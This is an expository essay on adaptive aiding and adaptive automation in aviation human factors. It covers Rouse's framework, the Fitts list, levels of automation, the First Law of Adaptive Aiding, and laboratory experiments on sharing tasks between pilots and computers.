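# Adaptive aiding and adaptive automation: sharing control between human and computer

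## What adaptive aiding is and the problem it was meant to solve

Adaptive aiding is a way of sharing work between a person and a computer. The computer helps only when the person needs help, and the person does the job by hand the rest of the time. The engineer William Rouse and his colleagues developed the idea from the mid-1970s, at first at the University of Illinois and mainly for aircraft cockpits. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers have argued since the 1950s over which jobs a designer should give to the machine and which to the person. Rouse answered that for many jobs the designer doesn't have to make a permanent choice.

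In a "pop-up" attack, a fighter pilot approaches low, then climbs sharply to bring the target into view, and has little time to aim. The pilot can both fly the aircraft and run its defences during the approach, but doing both during the climb is probably too much for one person. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes a scheme in which the computer takes over all the defensive measures only when the pilot starts the attack sequence.

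### The terms, and how authors differ over them

Parasuraman and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that automation is any device that does, wholly or partly, something the pilot used to do. In static automation, the designer fixes the division of work between human and machine, and it does not change during operation. In adaptive automation, the machine's share of the work changes during operation. A narrower definition also requires that the computer be able to start the change. Automation is adaptable if only the operator can change the machine's share. An autopilot that the pilot switches on for the cruise and off for the landing is adaptable, while the defensive computer in the pop-up attack is adaptive in the narrow sense. Adaptive aiding, Rouse's term, also treats manual work as the normal state, and a rule called the First Law of Adaptive Aiding limits the direction in which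 the computer may move tasks.

Authors do not keep to these distinctions. Inagaki (2003), in the handbook chapter *Adaptive Automation*, treats adaptive aiding and adaptive automation as synonyms. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, uses a narrow definition, in which the machine can turn itself on or off with or without the operator's explicit consent. Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, use a broader one, in which the designer, the user or the aid may do the adapting, so even a pilot choosing an autopilot mode counts. An experiment in which people turn on the automation themselves therefore tests adaptive automation under the broad definition, but tests its rival under the narrow one.

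A division of work can change without being adaptive. Inagaki imagines a crew who have set up their computer for an automatic landing on one runway when the controller, because of a strong wind, sends them to the opposite one, which has no equipment for automatic landings. They disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time. The work has moved from the computer to the pilots and left them worse off. Inagaki calls this change dynamic but not adaptive, because it was not based on any criterion about performance, safety or workload.

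### Dividing the work by lists

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. One of its chapters contains eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, and later engineers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the original. In paraphrase:

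| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising, and using procedures flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
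| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

A designer who took this list literally would automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. The list has had critics for decades. Some object that its statements are too general and include no numbers. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automatic systems, pointed out that designers need data about the particular context to use it, and that those data mostly don't exist. The objection that matters for adaptive aiding is that the list leaves out time. Even if people are better at some function, Inagaki argues, they may not be better at it after long hours or when they are short of time. A designer therefore has to decide who does what and when.

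De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that gives a simple and fairly accurate account of which functions engineers actually automate. They concede that machines have since overtaken people on some of the eleven points, and they note that Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Their argument may well succeed as a defence of a theory, but it does not help a designer with a pilot whose workload has just doubled, and they say explicitly that the theory is not meant to guide engineering decisions.

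Many designers never made this comparison. Andes and Rouse report that designers typically computerized everything they could and then made the remaining tasks as easy as possible for the humans. They also report that most aids built up to then had failed. Firms either never fielded them or found that operators did not use them. Andes and Rouse attribute these failures to rigidity in the aids or in the philosophy behind them. They argue for this explanation but do not test it with measurements, and aids that were simply not very good would have failed in the same way.

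An airliner shows what rigidity would cost if designers really insisted on it. Two of the functions in flight are lateral navigation (where the aircraft goes over the ground) and vertical navigation (its climb and descent). Pilots usually handle both at takeoff, may give the vertical part to the automation in the climb, often give it both in the cruise, and may take either back on the way down. If no function could ever change hands there would be just four possible designs: automate neither, the lateral one, the vertical one, or both, for the whole flight. Inagaki remarks that none of the four is practical, which is surely right. (Notice, though, that the pilots do the switching in this example. It makes the case for letting the division of work change, and leaves open whether a computer should ever start the change.)

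### What static automation costs

A fixed division of tasks is harmful mainly because people may not be able to monitor a machine and take over when it fails. De Winter and Dodou point to passages in the 1951 report where Fitts and his colleagues urge great caution about assuming that people can do this with a complex automatic machine, and warn that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. Bainbridge (1983) made the difficulty famous in *Ironies of Automation*, arguing that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them.

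Monitoring is the drawback of automation that experimenters have studied most directly. In 1981 Wickens and Kessel asked people to detect a sudden change in the control dynamics of a tracking task. Some people steered while watching for the change, and others only watched while the system steered itself. Those who only watched were significantly slower to notice the change. The proposed explanation was that the people who steered had a better mental picture of how the system behaved, because they could feel it through the controls as well as see it.

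Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that later results are mixed. Idaszak found in 1989 that people who controlled a simulated industrial process noticed alarms faster than people who only monitored it. But the monitoring group also had a film of nature scenes to watch and knew they would be questioned on it, so the film may have slowed them. Fuld, Liu and Wickens replaced tracking with a sorting task, in which participants had to catch customers assigned to the wrong one of three queues. Participants caught more errors when they believed a computer was doing the sorting. This experiment is also flawed, because the "computer" replayed each participant's earlier choices, and they had already seen the hard cases. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that the monitoring deficit may occur only in continuous tracking.

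A second drawback is the loss of situation awareness, the operator's up-to-date grasp of what is happening around the aircraft and inside its systems. People cite the early laboratory evidence for this loss more confidently than it warrants. Kibbe and Wilson ran three experiments with a simulated electronic-warfare display, then asked participants what had been on it. Those who had worked with automation remembered no less than those who had worked by hand. In a helicopter simulation by Bortolussi and Vidulich, however, pilots with an automatic altitude hold reacted significantly more slowly to unexpected events in the hover, even though they performed better and reported low workload.

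The only evidence Parasuraman and colleagues can cite for the loss of manual skill is pilots' behavior. Many pilots of highly automated aircraft often fly by hand because they fear losing their basic skills. This shows that the people best placed to judge the risk are worried about it, but it doesn't measure how much skill they lose.

Pilots also need time to take over when automation fails. McDaniel, who wrote about automation in fighter aircraft in 1988, estimated that a pilot who watches an automatic function continuously can intervene about one second after it fails. A pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has failed, refresh his picture of the situation and decide what to do. In many situations the aircraft won't survive that long. So if the automation of a critical function is less than perfectly reliable, the pilot can't safely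 look away from it, and the automation doesn't free his attention, which was the reason for installing it. Airline crews have had a milder version of this problem. Reprogramming the flight management computer for a late change of approach takes so much work at an already busy time that pilots usually switch it off and fly the approach manually.

Automation may not always bring these costs. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, a joint retrospective by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), Wickens reports that he and his colleagues found in 2010 that more automation did not necessarily make the response to failure worse. He contrasts this with the conventional view that more automation improves performance in routine conditions but worsens it when the automation fails, because people grow complacent and remember less about actions they did not generate themselves. Good displays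 may prevent some of the harm, and so may training people to expect the unexpected. Rouse's adaptive aiding is therefore one remedy among several. If a clearer display keeps the person monitoring the system alert, a designer may not need to keep handing the task back and forth.

### Levels of automation

Automation comes in degrees. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

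Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4. It can tell the pilots to climb, for example, but cannot move the controls itself. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, can run at several levels. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares a missile when triggered by an event such as an enemy aircraft coming within a set range, but the operator still presses the fire button. In fully automated mode, the ship's defences act without the operator, for cases where a human would be too slow.

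Parasuraman and colleagues describe a ten-level scale of automation drawn up by McDaniel. At level 6, "consent" automation, the system displays the action it is about to take and cannot take it until the pilot agrees. This is close to level 5 on Sheridan's scale. At McDaniel's level 9, "monitored" automation, the system carries out a series of operations that the pilot can watch but not change. Unlike static automation, which stays at one level, adaptive automation changes level during operation, and in some proposals the system chooses the level. Most designers of the time wanted the pilot to act as an executive who consents to each action, an arrangement close to McDaniel's level 6. However, giving consent adds work for a pilot who may already have too much.

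### From Illinois to the Navy programme

The general idea is older than Rouse's work. Parasuraman, in his part of the retrospective by Hancock and colleagues, traces it to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. Rouse's version began in 1974, in an Air Force project at Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. By his later account, which Inagaki quotes, the investigators were at first concerned with getting the technology to work and hardly at all with how pilots would deal with it. Then they found situations where the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two choices conflicted. This led them to ask who should do what, and so to Fitts's list. The list frustrated them because either party could do many of the tasks acceptably, and they saw no reason to tie each of those tasks to one performer.

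In a 1975 conference paper, *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, Rouse contrasted static with dynamic allocation and "competitive" with "cooperative" intelligence, and applied these ideas to a simulated job of detecting and correcting failures. In *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, Rouse (1977) proposed that people and computers should have overlapping responsibilities, and modelled the arrangement with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, then had people do a simulated flight-management job with a computer as the back-up decision maker. They varied how often events needed attention, how much the person had to do with controlling the aircraft, and how available the computer's help was, each at three levels.

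Rouse recalled that when his group first described the concept to pilots in 1974–75, their comments ranged "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 pilots were quite positive, though still conservative. In 1988 Rouse published the review of this work that later authors cite most. By then the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA were developing the idea in a large programme, the Pilot's Associate.

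The idea lacked evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that design guidelines still had to rest mostly on "armchair" analysis and opinion, and that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in the laboratory, the simulator or the cockpit. The Navy's programme, Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits, was an attempt to supply the experiments. The retrospective by Hancock and colleagues dates its start to 1980, but this is probably a slip, since Morrison's volume of May 1993 covers the programme's third and fourth years, which puts the start around 1989 or 1990. In that volume, Morrison, Cohen and Gluckman charted the possible combinations of trigger, form of help and kind of task. They marked each one as helpful, harmful or mixed, or used a figure scratching its head where there was little or no data.

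### Six questions for the designer

Rouse's framework, which grew out of work he published with Sandra Rouse in 1983, turns the idea into a set of decisions. Andes and Rouse give six questions, each with a range of answers:

1. What does the aid adapt to? It may suit a whole class of users or tasks, one particular user or task, or the state that user or task is in at a given moment.
2. Who does the adapting: the designer, the user or the aid?
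3. When does it happen? It can happen before operation, or during operation, either ahead of an expected change or in response to one.
4. What method does the aid use? It can make the task easier (transformation), do part of it (partitioning) or do all of it (allocation).
5. On what basis does anyone decide that help is due? One can measure the person's performance or the demands of the work, or use a model that predicts them.
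6. How do the person and the aid communicate? Explicit messages are clear but take time and attention. Letting the aid infer what the person is doing is cheaper, and the inference is sometimes wrong.

In the pop-up attack, the aid adapts to the current state of the task, makes the change itself, and takes over all the defensive work. It acts in advance, without waiting to see whether the pilot is struggling. The fifth question is harder to answer here because the computer reacts to an event in the mission rather than measuring or modeling the pilot. Parasuraman and colleagues add such "critical events" to Rouse's two bases for adaptation.

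The answers also constrain one another. For instance, a designer cannot adapt the aid to a pilot's state at a particular second of a flight, because the designer isn't there. Even within these constraints, the questions allow a wide range of answers. Andes and Rouse gave the same fighter mission, broken into 42 events, to three specialists working alone and a fourth paired with a former Air Force pilot, and asked what aiding they would specify for each event. All four specialists knew the framework well, but one participant chose no aid 5% of the time and another 43%.

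## Starting from manual control: the First Law of Adaptive Aiding

The specialist in Andes and Rouse's exercise who hardly ever left the pilot unaided treated the computer's help as the normal state. Rouse's own version of adaptive aiding starts from manual control. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) quotes Rouse's 1988 statement that aiding should increase when human performance "will unacceptably degrade without aiding".

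The word "unacceptably" means that the designer asks whether the person can do the task well enough, even if the computer could do it better. A designer working from Fitts's list asks which of them is better. If the computer is always slightly better, that designer will give it the task permanently, while Rouse's rule leaves the task with the person. Andes and Rouse don't really separate the two questions. One of their design principles treats variation in the relative abilities of user and aid as the main reason to adapt, which means repeating Fitts's comparison from minute to minute.

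### The case for a manual default

The argument is roughly that people can do the task well enough by hand most of the time. Doing it keeps them attentive and in practice, so they can tell whether the computer is doing the task properly and take over if it isn't. The computer should therefore help only when the person would otherwise fail.

Whether people do well enough by hand depends on the job, and so does how much performance is lost by having them do it. Suppose, in an invented example, that a person working by hand identifies 90% of the vehicles on a display and a computer identifies 95%. The computer breaks down in some share *p* of episodes, and a person who has been relying on it then identifies only 40%. Relying on the computer gives an average of 95(1 − *p*) + 40*p* percent, while working by hand gives 90. The two are equal when *p* is one in eleven. If the computer breaks down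 less often than that, working by hand by default misses more vehicles than relying on the computer. At a breakdown rate of 1%, the manual default is better only if missing a vehicle during a breakdown matters about ten times as much as missing one at any other time.

That may well be true in a fighter under attack, but it probably isn't in a parcel depot. Defaulting to manual control protects against the aid's errors, so as the aid gets more reliable, the default offers less protection while its drawbacks stay the same.

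The claim that doing a task keeps people's attention on it has some support, though laboratory results are mixed for tasks other than continuous tracking. Classic watch-keeping studies found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* gives rapid decline under static automation as the reason for introducing adaptive automation, in which people do small manual tasks from time to time. If these occasional tasks are enough to keep people alert, then the need for alertness doesn't justify making manual work the normal state.

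Practice seems a stronger reason for starting from manual control. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett, quoted by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, distinguishes between supervising an autopilot when you're used to flying by hand and supervising one when you aren't. As systems become more powerful, she says, "You get pushed further from the core work of flying the vehicle." The person still has to recognize when to step in.

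But a manual default lets people practise the task only when their workload is low, because the computer takes over when it is high. In the pop-up attack, the pilot would run the defences by hand during every approach and never during a climb. If the defensive computer failed in the climb, the pilot would have to do both jobs at once for the first time. Skill from easy conditions presumably carries over to some extent, but a designer who relies on this should probably also make pilots fly some climbs in the simulator with the aid switched off.

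People who do a task themselves may still misjudge an aid for it. Andes and Rouse credit a 1986 report by Morris and Rouse with the finding that users can believe they perform better than they do, and may want an aid to be better than themselves. As a result, an aid may have to be much better than its users before they accept it. To choose between themselves and a computer, people need to know how well each performs, and doing the job by hand evidently doesn't guarantee that they know how well they do it.

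There is also another way to judge an aid, which is to have the right information about it. Andes and Rouse list three kinds: when to use the aid, how it does its work, and what its normal output looks like, so that the user can tell whether it is working properly. A display could supply all of this to someone who hasn't done the task by hand for months. (Whether that person would know what to make of it is another matter.)

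### The First Law

If help should come only when the person is overloaded, either the person or the computer has to notice the overload. Rouse thought the person was badly placed to do this. In the passage that Prinzel quotes, he considers it quite likely that the aid will have to start the change, because the person who needs help already has too much to do. The computer must therefore be able to take over a task without being asked.

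Under the First Law of Adaptive Aiding, a computer may take a task from a person but may not give one to a person. This is a paraphrase; Rouse's exact wording and the place where he first published the rule under that name are unconfirmed.

Andes and Rouse set out the principle behind the rule in 1992, crediting it to work that Rouse, Geddes and Curry published in 1986 and 1987. The aid may start the "off-loading" of the user, and the user takes tasks back. This avoids what they call "hot potato" trading, in which person and computer keep passing a task back and forth. They add that the asymmetry may help users feel in charge of the overall system.

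Despite its name, the First Law is design advice. Andes and Rouse write that the arrangement "appears" to be a viable way of avoiding the problem, and they include it in a list of principles they call tentative and incomplete. The main argument for it is what happens when designers don't follow it.

### One gust of wind under three rules

In a hypothetical example, a pilot steers by hand while identifying vehicles on a display, and a computer can also identify the vehicles. The pilot can handle a load of 10 units. Steering takes 5 units in calm air and 8 in gusts, and identifying vehicles takes 4, so the pilot can do both jobs in calm air (9 units) but not in gusts (12 units). Every five seconds, the computer estimates the load and compares it with the pilot's limit. Then a gust arrives and lasts for one minute.

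| | Either side may move the task | Only the pilot may move it | The computer may take it, and only the pilot may take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | Pilot identifies, load 9 | Pilot identifies, load 9 | Pilot identifies, load 9 |
| Gust begins | Load 12, computer takes the task | Load 12 | Load 12, computer takes the task |
| Five seconds later | Load 8, computer gives the task back | Load 12, or 8 if the pilot has switched the computer on | Load 8, computer keeps the task |
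| Rest of the minute | Task changes hands every five seconds | Load 12, or 8 if the pilot has switched the computer on | Load 8, computer keeps the task |
| Calm again | Pilot identifies, load 9 | Computer, if on, continues until the pilot switches it off | Computer continues until the pilot takes the task back |

When either the pilot or the computer may move the task, the computer's help doesn't last. Once the computer takes over the identifying, the pilot's load falls to 8. That is under the limit, so the computer gives the task back, the load rises to 12, and the cycle starts again. The task changes hands twelve times in the minute, and the pilot is overloaded for half of that time.

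Each handover can also cause mistakes. Suppose the pilot is watching the horizon when the computer hands back the task of identifying vehicles, and misses the message. The pilot assumes the computer is still doing the task, so a vehicle crosses the display without either of them checking it. A little later, the pilot spots an unlabelled vehicle and starts identifying it just as the computer takes the task again. Both then report the same vehicle, possibly under different labels. Andes and Rouse describe the same two outcomes in systems where the computer predicts what the user is about to do instead of exchanging messages. As the predictions get worse, some tasks don't get done and others get done twice.

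The same back-and-forth occurred in a simulation in *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, where a controller that could reassign tasks at every time step repeatedly raised and lowered the number of manual tasks. The operator's performance took several steps to recover after a change, and such frequent changes may add to the operator's load. In the next version, if the performance error was between 0.2 and 0.8, the controller moved one task to the machine and then kept the allocation fixed for two steps. If the error was below 0.2, it changed nothing.

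However, a designer can impose a waiting period without banning the computer from giving tasks to people. The computer could also avoid the trading in the gust by adding the identification task's 4 units to the pilot's current load before returning the task. The total would be 12 during the gust, so the computer would keep the task, and 9 in calm air, so it would give the task back. Hot-potato trading, the reason Andes and Rouse offer for the asymmetry, is therefore a rather weak one. It shows that a crude two-way rule is bad, but a designer can fix such a rule in other ways.

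The vehicle that nobody was looking at makes a better case. A person who takes a task knows about it, because taking it was their own act. A person who receives one may not. If the computer takes a task and the pilot fails to notice, both of them do it. If the computer gives a task and the pilot fails to notice, neither of them does. For most tasks, the second mistake is worse. (There are exceptions. Two parties steering the same aircraft in different directions, or each firing a missile at the same target, can do a lot of harm.)

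Letting only the pilot move the task would prevent both the trading and the unnoticed handback. But at the start of the gust, the pilot would have to recognize the overload, decide to do something about it and work the switch, all at a load of 12. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a milder form of this rule. The battery is a computer test in which people do several tasks at once, each with its own automation switch. The computer tracks performance on each task and, if the experimenter has enabled the feature, flashes lights to prompt the person to turn on the automation when performance falls below a threshold. The person still has to work the switch. The lights help the person notice the problem, but they are also one more thing to look at.

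Under the First Law, the task moves to the computer once, during the gust, and stays there. The pilot gets help without asking for it and never receives a task unexpectedly. But when the air turns calm, the computer keeps doing the identifying even though the pilot's load is 5, which leaves plenty of room for it.

### Who is in charge when the aid is off

Rouse's group could test experimentally who should move tasks between the person and the computer. In *Adaptive Aiding for Symbiotic Human-Computer Control*, Morris, Rouse and Frey describe a laboratory set-up in which people look for targets while doing a tracking task. They chose target spotting because it depends heavily on recognizing patterns, to which both people and computers can contribute something important. They added the tracking task to vary how busy people were, since they expected an aid for target spotting to be more useful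 at some workloads than at others.

Morris, Rouse and Ward (1988) report two experiments of this kind in *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment*. The tracking task was compensatory, meaning that the display showed only the error, which the person kept trying to cancel. It was also "subcritical", meaning that the error grew if left alone, but slowly enough for a person to keep it under control. Either the person or the computer could identify targets. One condition had no aid. In another, the participants decided when the computer should identify targets, and in a third the computer decided, using models of human performance.

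Morris and Ward's experiments with Rouse had four main results:

- Overall performance was better with an aid available than without one.
- The need for the aid depended on what the person had just been doing as well as on what they were doing now.
- Having an aid available improved performance even while the person was working without it, but only if the participants were in charge of the allocation.
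- Overall performance was better when the computer decided, yet the participants preferred to decide for themselves.

Andes and Rouse attribute matching findings to the 1986 report by Morris and Rouse, which probably describes the same experiments. The summary published in 1988 gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

It's odd that an aid should help while it is off. One explanation is that people who have to decide when to use the computer monitor their own performance, and this makes them do better. If the computer decides, they have no particular reason to monitor themselves. The manual default is meant to have a similar effect, but here the benefit comes from controlling the allocation and not simply from doing the task.

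Another possible explanation is that people who can choose when to use the aid use it for the hard stretches and keep the easy ones, so their unaided work looks better because it was easier. The computer in the automatic condition also chose when to provide aid, but participants could sense a hard stretch coming in ways that a model of human performance might not capture. This selection could explain the result unless the comparison used equally hard stretches in each condition. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could set some periods in advance when nobody may use the aid, and compare performance in those periods.

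In the experiments, total performance was better with the computer in charge of allocation. Andes and Rouse therefore go further than the evidence when they conclude from the finding that keeping the user in charge may improve total system performance. Automatic allocation more than offset whatever participants gained in their unaided work by controlling the aid, either by using the aid more or by using it at better moments. A designer could still leave the user in charge, for instance to protect unaided performance in case the aid breaks down, but this is the insurance argument again, and it means accepting lower everyday performance.

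None of the three conditions tested the First Law, under which the computer takes tasks and only the person can take them back. Participants either controlled the allocation or left it to the computer. The First Law looks like a compromise between the two aided conditions, combining the computer's timing in taking tasks with the person's judgment in taking them back, but it may not keep the advantages of both. Unaided performance improved only when people controlled the allocation, and under the First Law they make only half the decisions. They might still watch their own performance, since they have to decide when to take a task back, or they might stop because the computer will step in whenever they do badly.

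The finding about earlier demands gives some support to the human half of the rule. After a hard stretch, people may still be catching up, so they may not be ready for more work even when the computer measures a low workload. The person is likely to know this better than a computer that measures only the present workload. This is an argument against the improved arithmetic that would have returned the identifying as soon as the gust ended. The argument isn't decisive, because a better model could take recent work into account, and people who overrate their own performance may also take tasks back too early.

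### Taking a task without asking

The First Law starts with the computer acting without being asked, even though the law sounds protective of the person. A pilot who can take the task back afterwards has still lost control of it for a while, and the length of that period is unpredictable if the pilot hasn't noticed the change.

The pilot's legal responsibility strengthens this objection. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett said that a human can delegate authority to an automatic system and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Under US rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight however much automation is in use. If the computer takes over the defences by itself, the pilot is responsible for what it does with them despite not having delegated them.

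One reply is that the pilot did hand them over, earlier. Before the mission, with time to think, a pilot can agree that the computer will run the defences from the moment the climb begins, and that is real delegation. The reply works for the pop-up attack, where the trigger is a definite event that the pilot knows about and causes. It works less well if the trigger is an estimate of the pilot's workload, because nobody can say in advance when the computer will act. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a recent review, separates three claims that designers tend to treat as one: that a measurement is credible, that it identifies a psychological state, and that it justifies stepping in. A pilot who agrees to be helped "when I'm overloaded" accepts all three, but good evidence for one isn't evidence for the next.

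As a second reply, Andes and Rouse want the user to be able to pre-empt the computer's changes, an idea they credit to Chu and Rouse, and they want it always to be very clear whether the person or the computer is supposed to be doing a task. With both in place, the computer takes a task only if the pilot lets it. But stopping the computer takes time and attention, and the computer acts when the pilot has little of either. In practice, the pilot has the most authority before the busy period, when setting the conditions, and after it, when taking tasks back.

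The language in which Andes and Rouse defend the principle is also a bit worrying. They want users to "feel" that they are in charge, even if they have delegated authority to the aid. Feeling in charge may well matter for whether pilots accept a system, and Morris and colleagues' participants clearly liked making the decisions. But it is possible to feel in charge of a system that in fact decides everything important. If the argument for the First Law is that the pilot bears the responsibility, then the pilot needs the power to stop the computer, and a reassuring display won't do. (Some designers argue that in certain emergencies the computer should have the last word anyway, which would overturn the principle and not just qualify it.)

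### Tasks that do not come back

A different weakness appears when the gust ends and the air is calm. The computer takes tasks automatically, but the person has to make an effort to take them back. Someone who has been busy may forget, may be enjoying the rest, or may see no reason to interrupt a computer that is doing fine. Over many busy periods, the computer could accumulate tasks that the person doesn't take back.

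A little arithmetic shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the pilot has the task, and the computer takes it in a share *a* of busy spells. When the computer has it, the pilot takes it back in a share *r* of the quiet spells that follow. In the long run, the share of quiet spells that end with the task in the pilot's hands is

*m* = *r* / (*a* + *r* − *ar*).

If the computer takes the task in half of the busy spells and the pilot takes it back in one quiet spell out of five, *m* is one third, so two thirds of quiet spells end with the computer doing a task that the pilot could do by hand. If the pilot always takes the task back, *m* is 1 and the manual default holds. If the pilot never does, *m* falls to 0 and the aircraft ends up with static automation that no designer chose.

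This puts the First Law in conflict with the argument for starting from manual control, which was meant to keep people involved and in practice. If people don't take tasks back, the First Law forbids the computer to force them to. Later designers have often broken this rule to get the benefits Rouse wanted from manual work. *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving* describes systems that respond to an inattentive driver by switching to a lower level of automation, or even by handing over control entirely, to get the driver involved again. The small manual tasks prescribed as a remedy for static automation have the same purpose.

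They also show what is right about the law, since an inattentive driver is the person least likely to notice that the car has handed back control. Experiments have to establish how well people cope with returned tasks, but a designer can reduce the drift without returning any task unannounced. The computer can remind the pilot that it is still identifying targets, and continue until the pilot agrees to take over. This respects the First Law because the computer only offers the task. If the pilot keeps ignoring the reminders, the designer has to decide whether the pilot's practice matters more than the pilot's right to refuse.

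Rouse did not always follow the rule himself. In a design that Chu and Rouse published in 1979, the computer relinquished work on its own. This could be a counterexample or an earlier view that he gave up, but much depends on what "relinquish" means. Suppose the work consists of separate events, such as warnings that someone has to check. A computer that finishes its current warning and doesn't take the next one leaves nothing half done. The pilot is responsible for any warning the computer hasn't taken, including the next one. But the pilot still needs to know that the computer has stopped, or the next warning will go unanswered, like the vehicle in the gust.

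Continuous work such as steering has no such natural break, so a computer that stops steering always stops partway through. Andes and Rouse ask designers to distinguish between these kinds of task. In their exercise, once the designer had allocated a task to the computer, the computer completed it unless the operator chose to take it back. Handling a warning is soon complete, and control can then return to the operator by default, but steering may not be complete until the landing.

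Even the strictest version of the First Law covers only the transfers that a designer intends. When a sensor fails or the aid meets a situation it can't handle, the task returns to the person whether or not anyone has accepted it. The person also gets the least warning of these handbacks, and is likely to be less ready for them the longer the computer has kept the task.

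## Choosing which tasks to share and what form the help takes

A designer who starts from manual control still has to decide which tasks the computer may take. Bindewald (2015), in *Adaptive Automation Design and Implementation*, charts tasks by how well a person does each one and how well a machine does it. If only one of them does a task satisfactorily, that one gets it. Switching a task between them makes sense only if both do it well enough, and the designer can then let the person's share of such tasks vary with the workload.

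Whole tasks are a coarse unit for dividing work, though, because a computer may be good at searching a landscape but bad at identifying what it finds. The designer therefore also has to choose among Rouse's three forms of help: transformation, partitioning and allocation.

### One task under three forms of help

Suppose a pilot flying low has to find objects on the ground, identify them, and mark the enemy vehicles for attack. Under transformation, the computer might filter clutter out of the sensor picture, while the pilot still does all three jobs. Under partitioning, it might search the ground and flag likely objects, leaving the pilot to identify and mark them. Under allocation, the computer does all three jobs and the pilot only flies. Andes and Rouse admit that the boundaries between these forms are blurred, and suggest telling them apart by whether the person does the task, shares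 it, or has no active part in it.

They say that partitioning requires the person and the aid to exchange information, while allocation needs no coordination beyond telling the operator about it. The claim about allocation holds for doing the task but not for checking it. Bindewald uses the term "inherent" tasks for work that arises only because the designer has assigned a function to a particular party. A pilot who searches alone, for example, never has to look for the computer's flag or wonder whether the computer has finished with a valley.

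Transformation can require coordination, because switching it on in the middle of a task changes what the person is looking at. If the filter comes on while the pilot is studying a faint shape, the shape may disappear, and the pilot can't tell whether a vehicle has driven off or the filter has removed the shape.

Some invented figures show how these costs add up for each real target:

| Help | What the pilot does | Seconds |
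|---|---|---|
| None | Searches (6), identifies (3), marks (1) | 10 |
| Transformation | Searches a cleaner picture (3), identifies (3), marks (1) | 7 |
| Partitioning | Finds the computer's flag (1), identifies (3), marks (1) | 5 |
| Allocation, checking every target | Finds the computer's mark (1), identifies (3) | 4 |
| Allocation, checking one target in four | Does the same check a quarter as often | 1 on average |

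A pilot who checks everything saves only one second by moving from partitioning to allocation. Nearly all the extra benefit of allocation comes from not checking, so that benefit depends on how far the pilot can safely trust the computer. The pilot also needs four seconds to find and reject each false flag, so partitioning takes as long as working by hand when there are five false flags for every four real targets.

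*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared partitioning and allocation on a similar task. Twelve pilots, whose flying experience ranged from under 100 to 5,500 hours, steered a simulated aircraft along a displayed path, corrected faults shown by five lights and four gauges, and dealt with ground targets shaped like cubes, spheres or pyramids. Each shape required a particular weapon. The pilots did everything by hand in three four-minute trials. In one six-minute trial the computer found and identified the targets and the pilot released the weapon, and in another the computer did the whole targeting task.

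The pilots steered most accurately when the computer did all the targeting, less accurately when they released the weapons themselves, and least accurately when they did everything by hand. But they noticed faults on the lights and gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than with full automation (3.81 seconds), though neither time differed significantly from manual performance. They reported no difference in workload.

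Having to count targets may have slowed the pilots under full automation. Hancock told them he would ask afterwards how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, so they had to watch it and keep count. The result may therefore not mean that taking part in the targeting kept pilots alert. The pilots also had help with steering in every trial, because the displayed path was itself a transformation, designed to make steering easier. Hancock thinks this help may explain why the pilots reported no difference in workload.

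Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The best support for this in his experiment is probably the error deliberately built into each automated trial, in which the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. With partial automation the pilot could decline to fire, but with full automation could only count the error. Johnson (2025) provides some wider support for dividing tasks like this, citing laboratory work in which intermediate levels of automation improved performance and supported situation awareness, compared with both fully manual and fully automatic control.

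### Helping with the new task or the old one

When something new demands a pilot's attention, the computer can help with the new task or take over something the pilot was already doing. Andes and Rouse call these the foreground and background tasks. In the fighter mission they gave to designers, four aircraft are on patrol when a command aircraft sends them details of a group approaching from about 150 miles away. The pilots' foreground tasks are to compare the details with their own sensor readings, identify the targets, assess the raid and work out who should attack what. In the background, they must still stay in formation and support one another. The computer could help with the foreground tasks by sorting the targets, or take over the background task of holding the formation.

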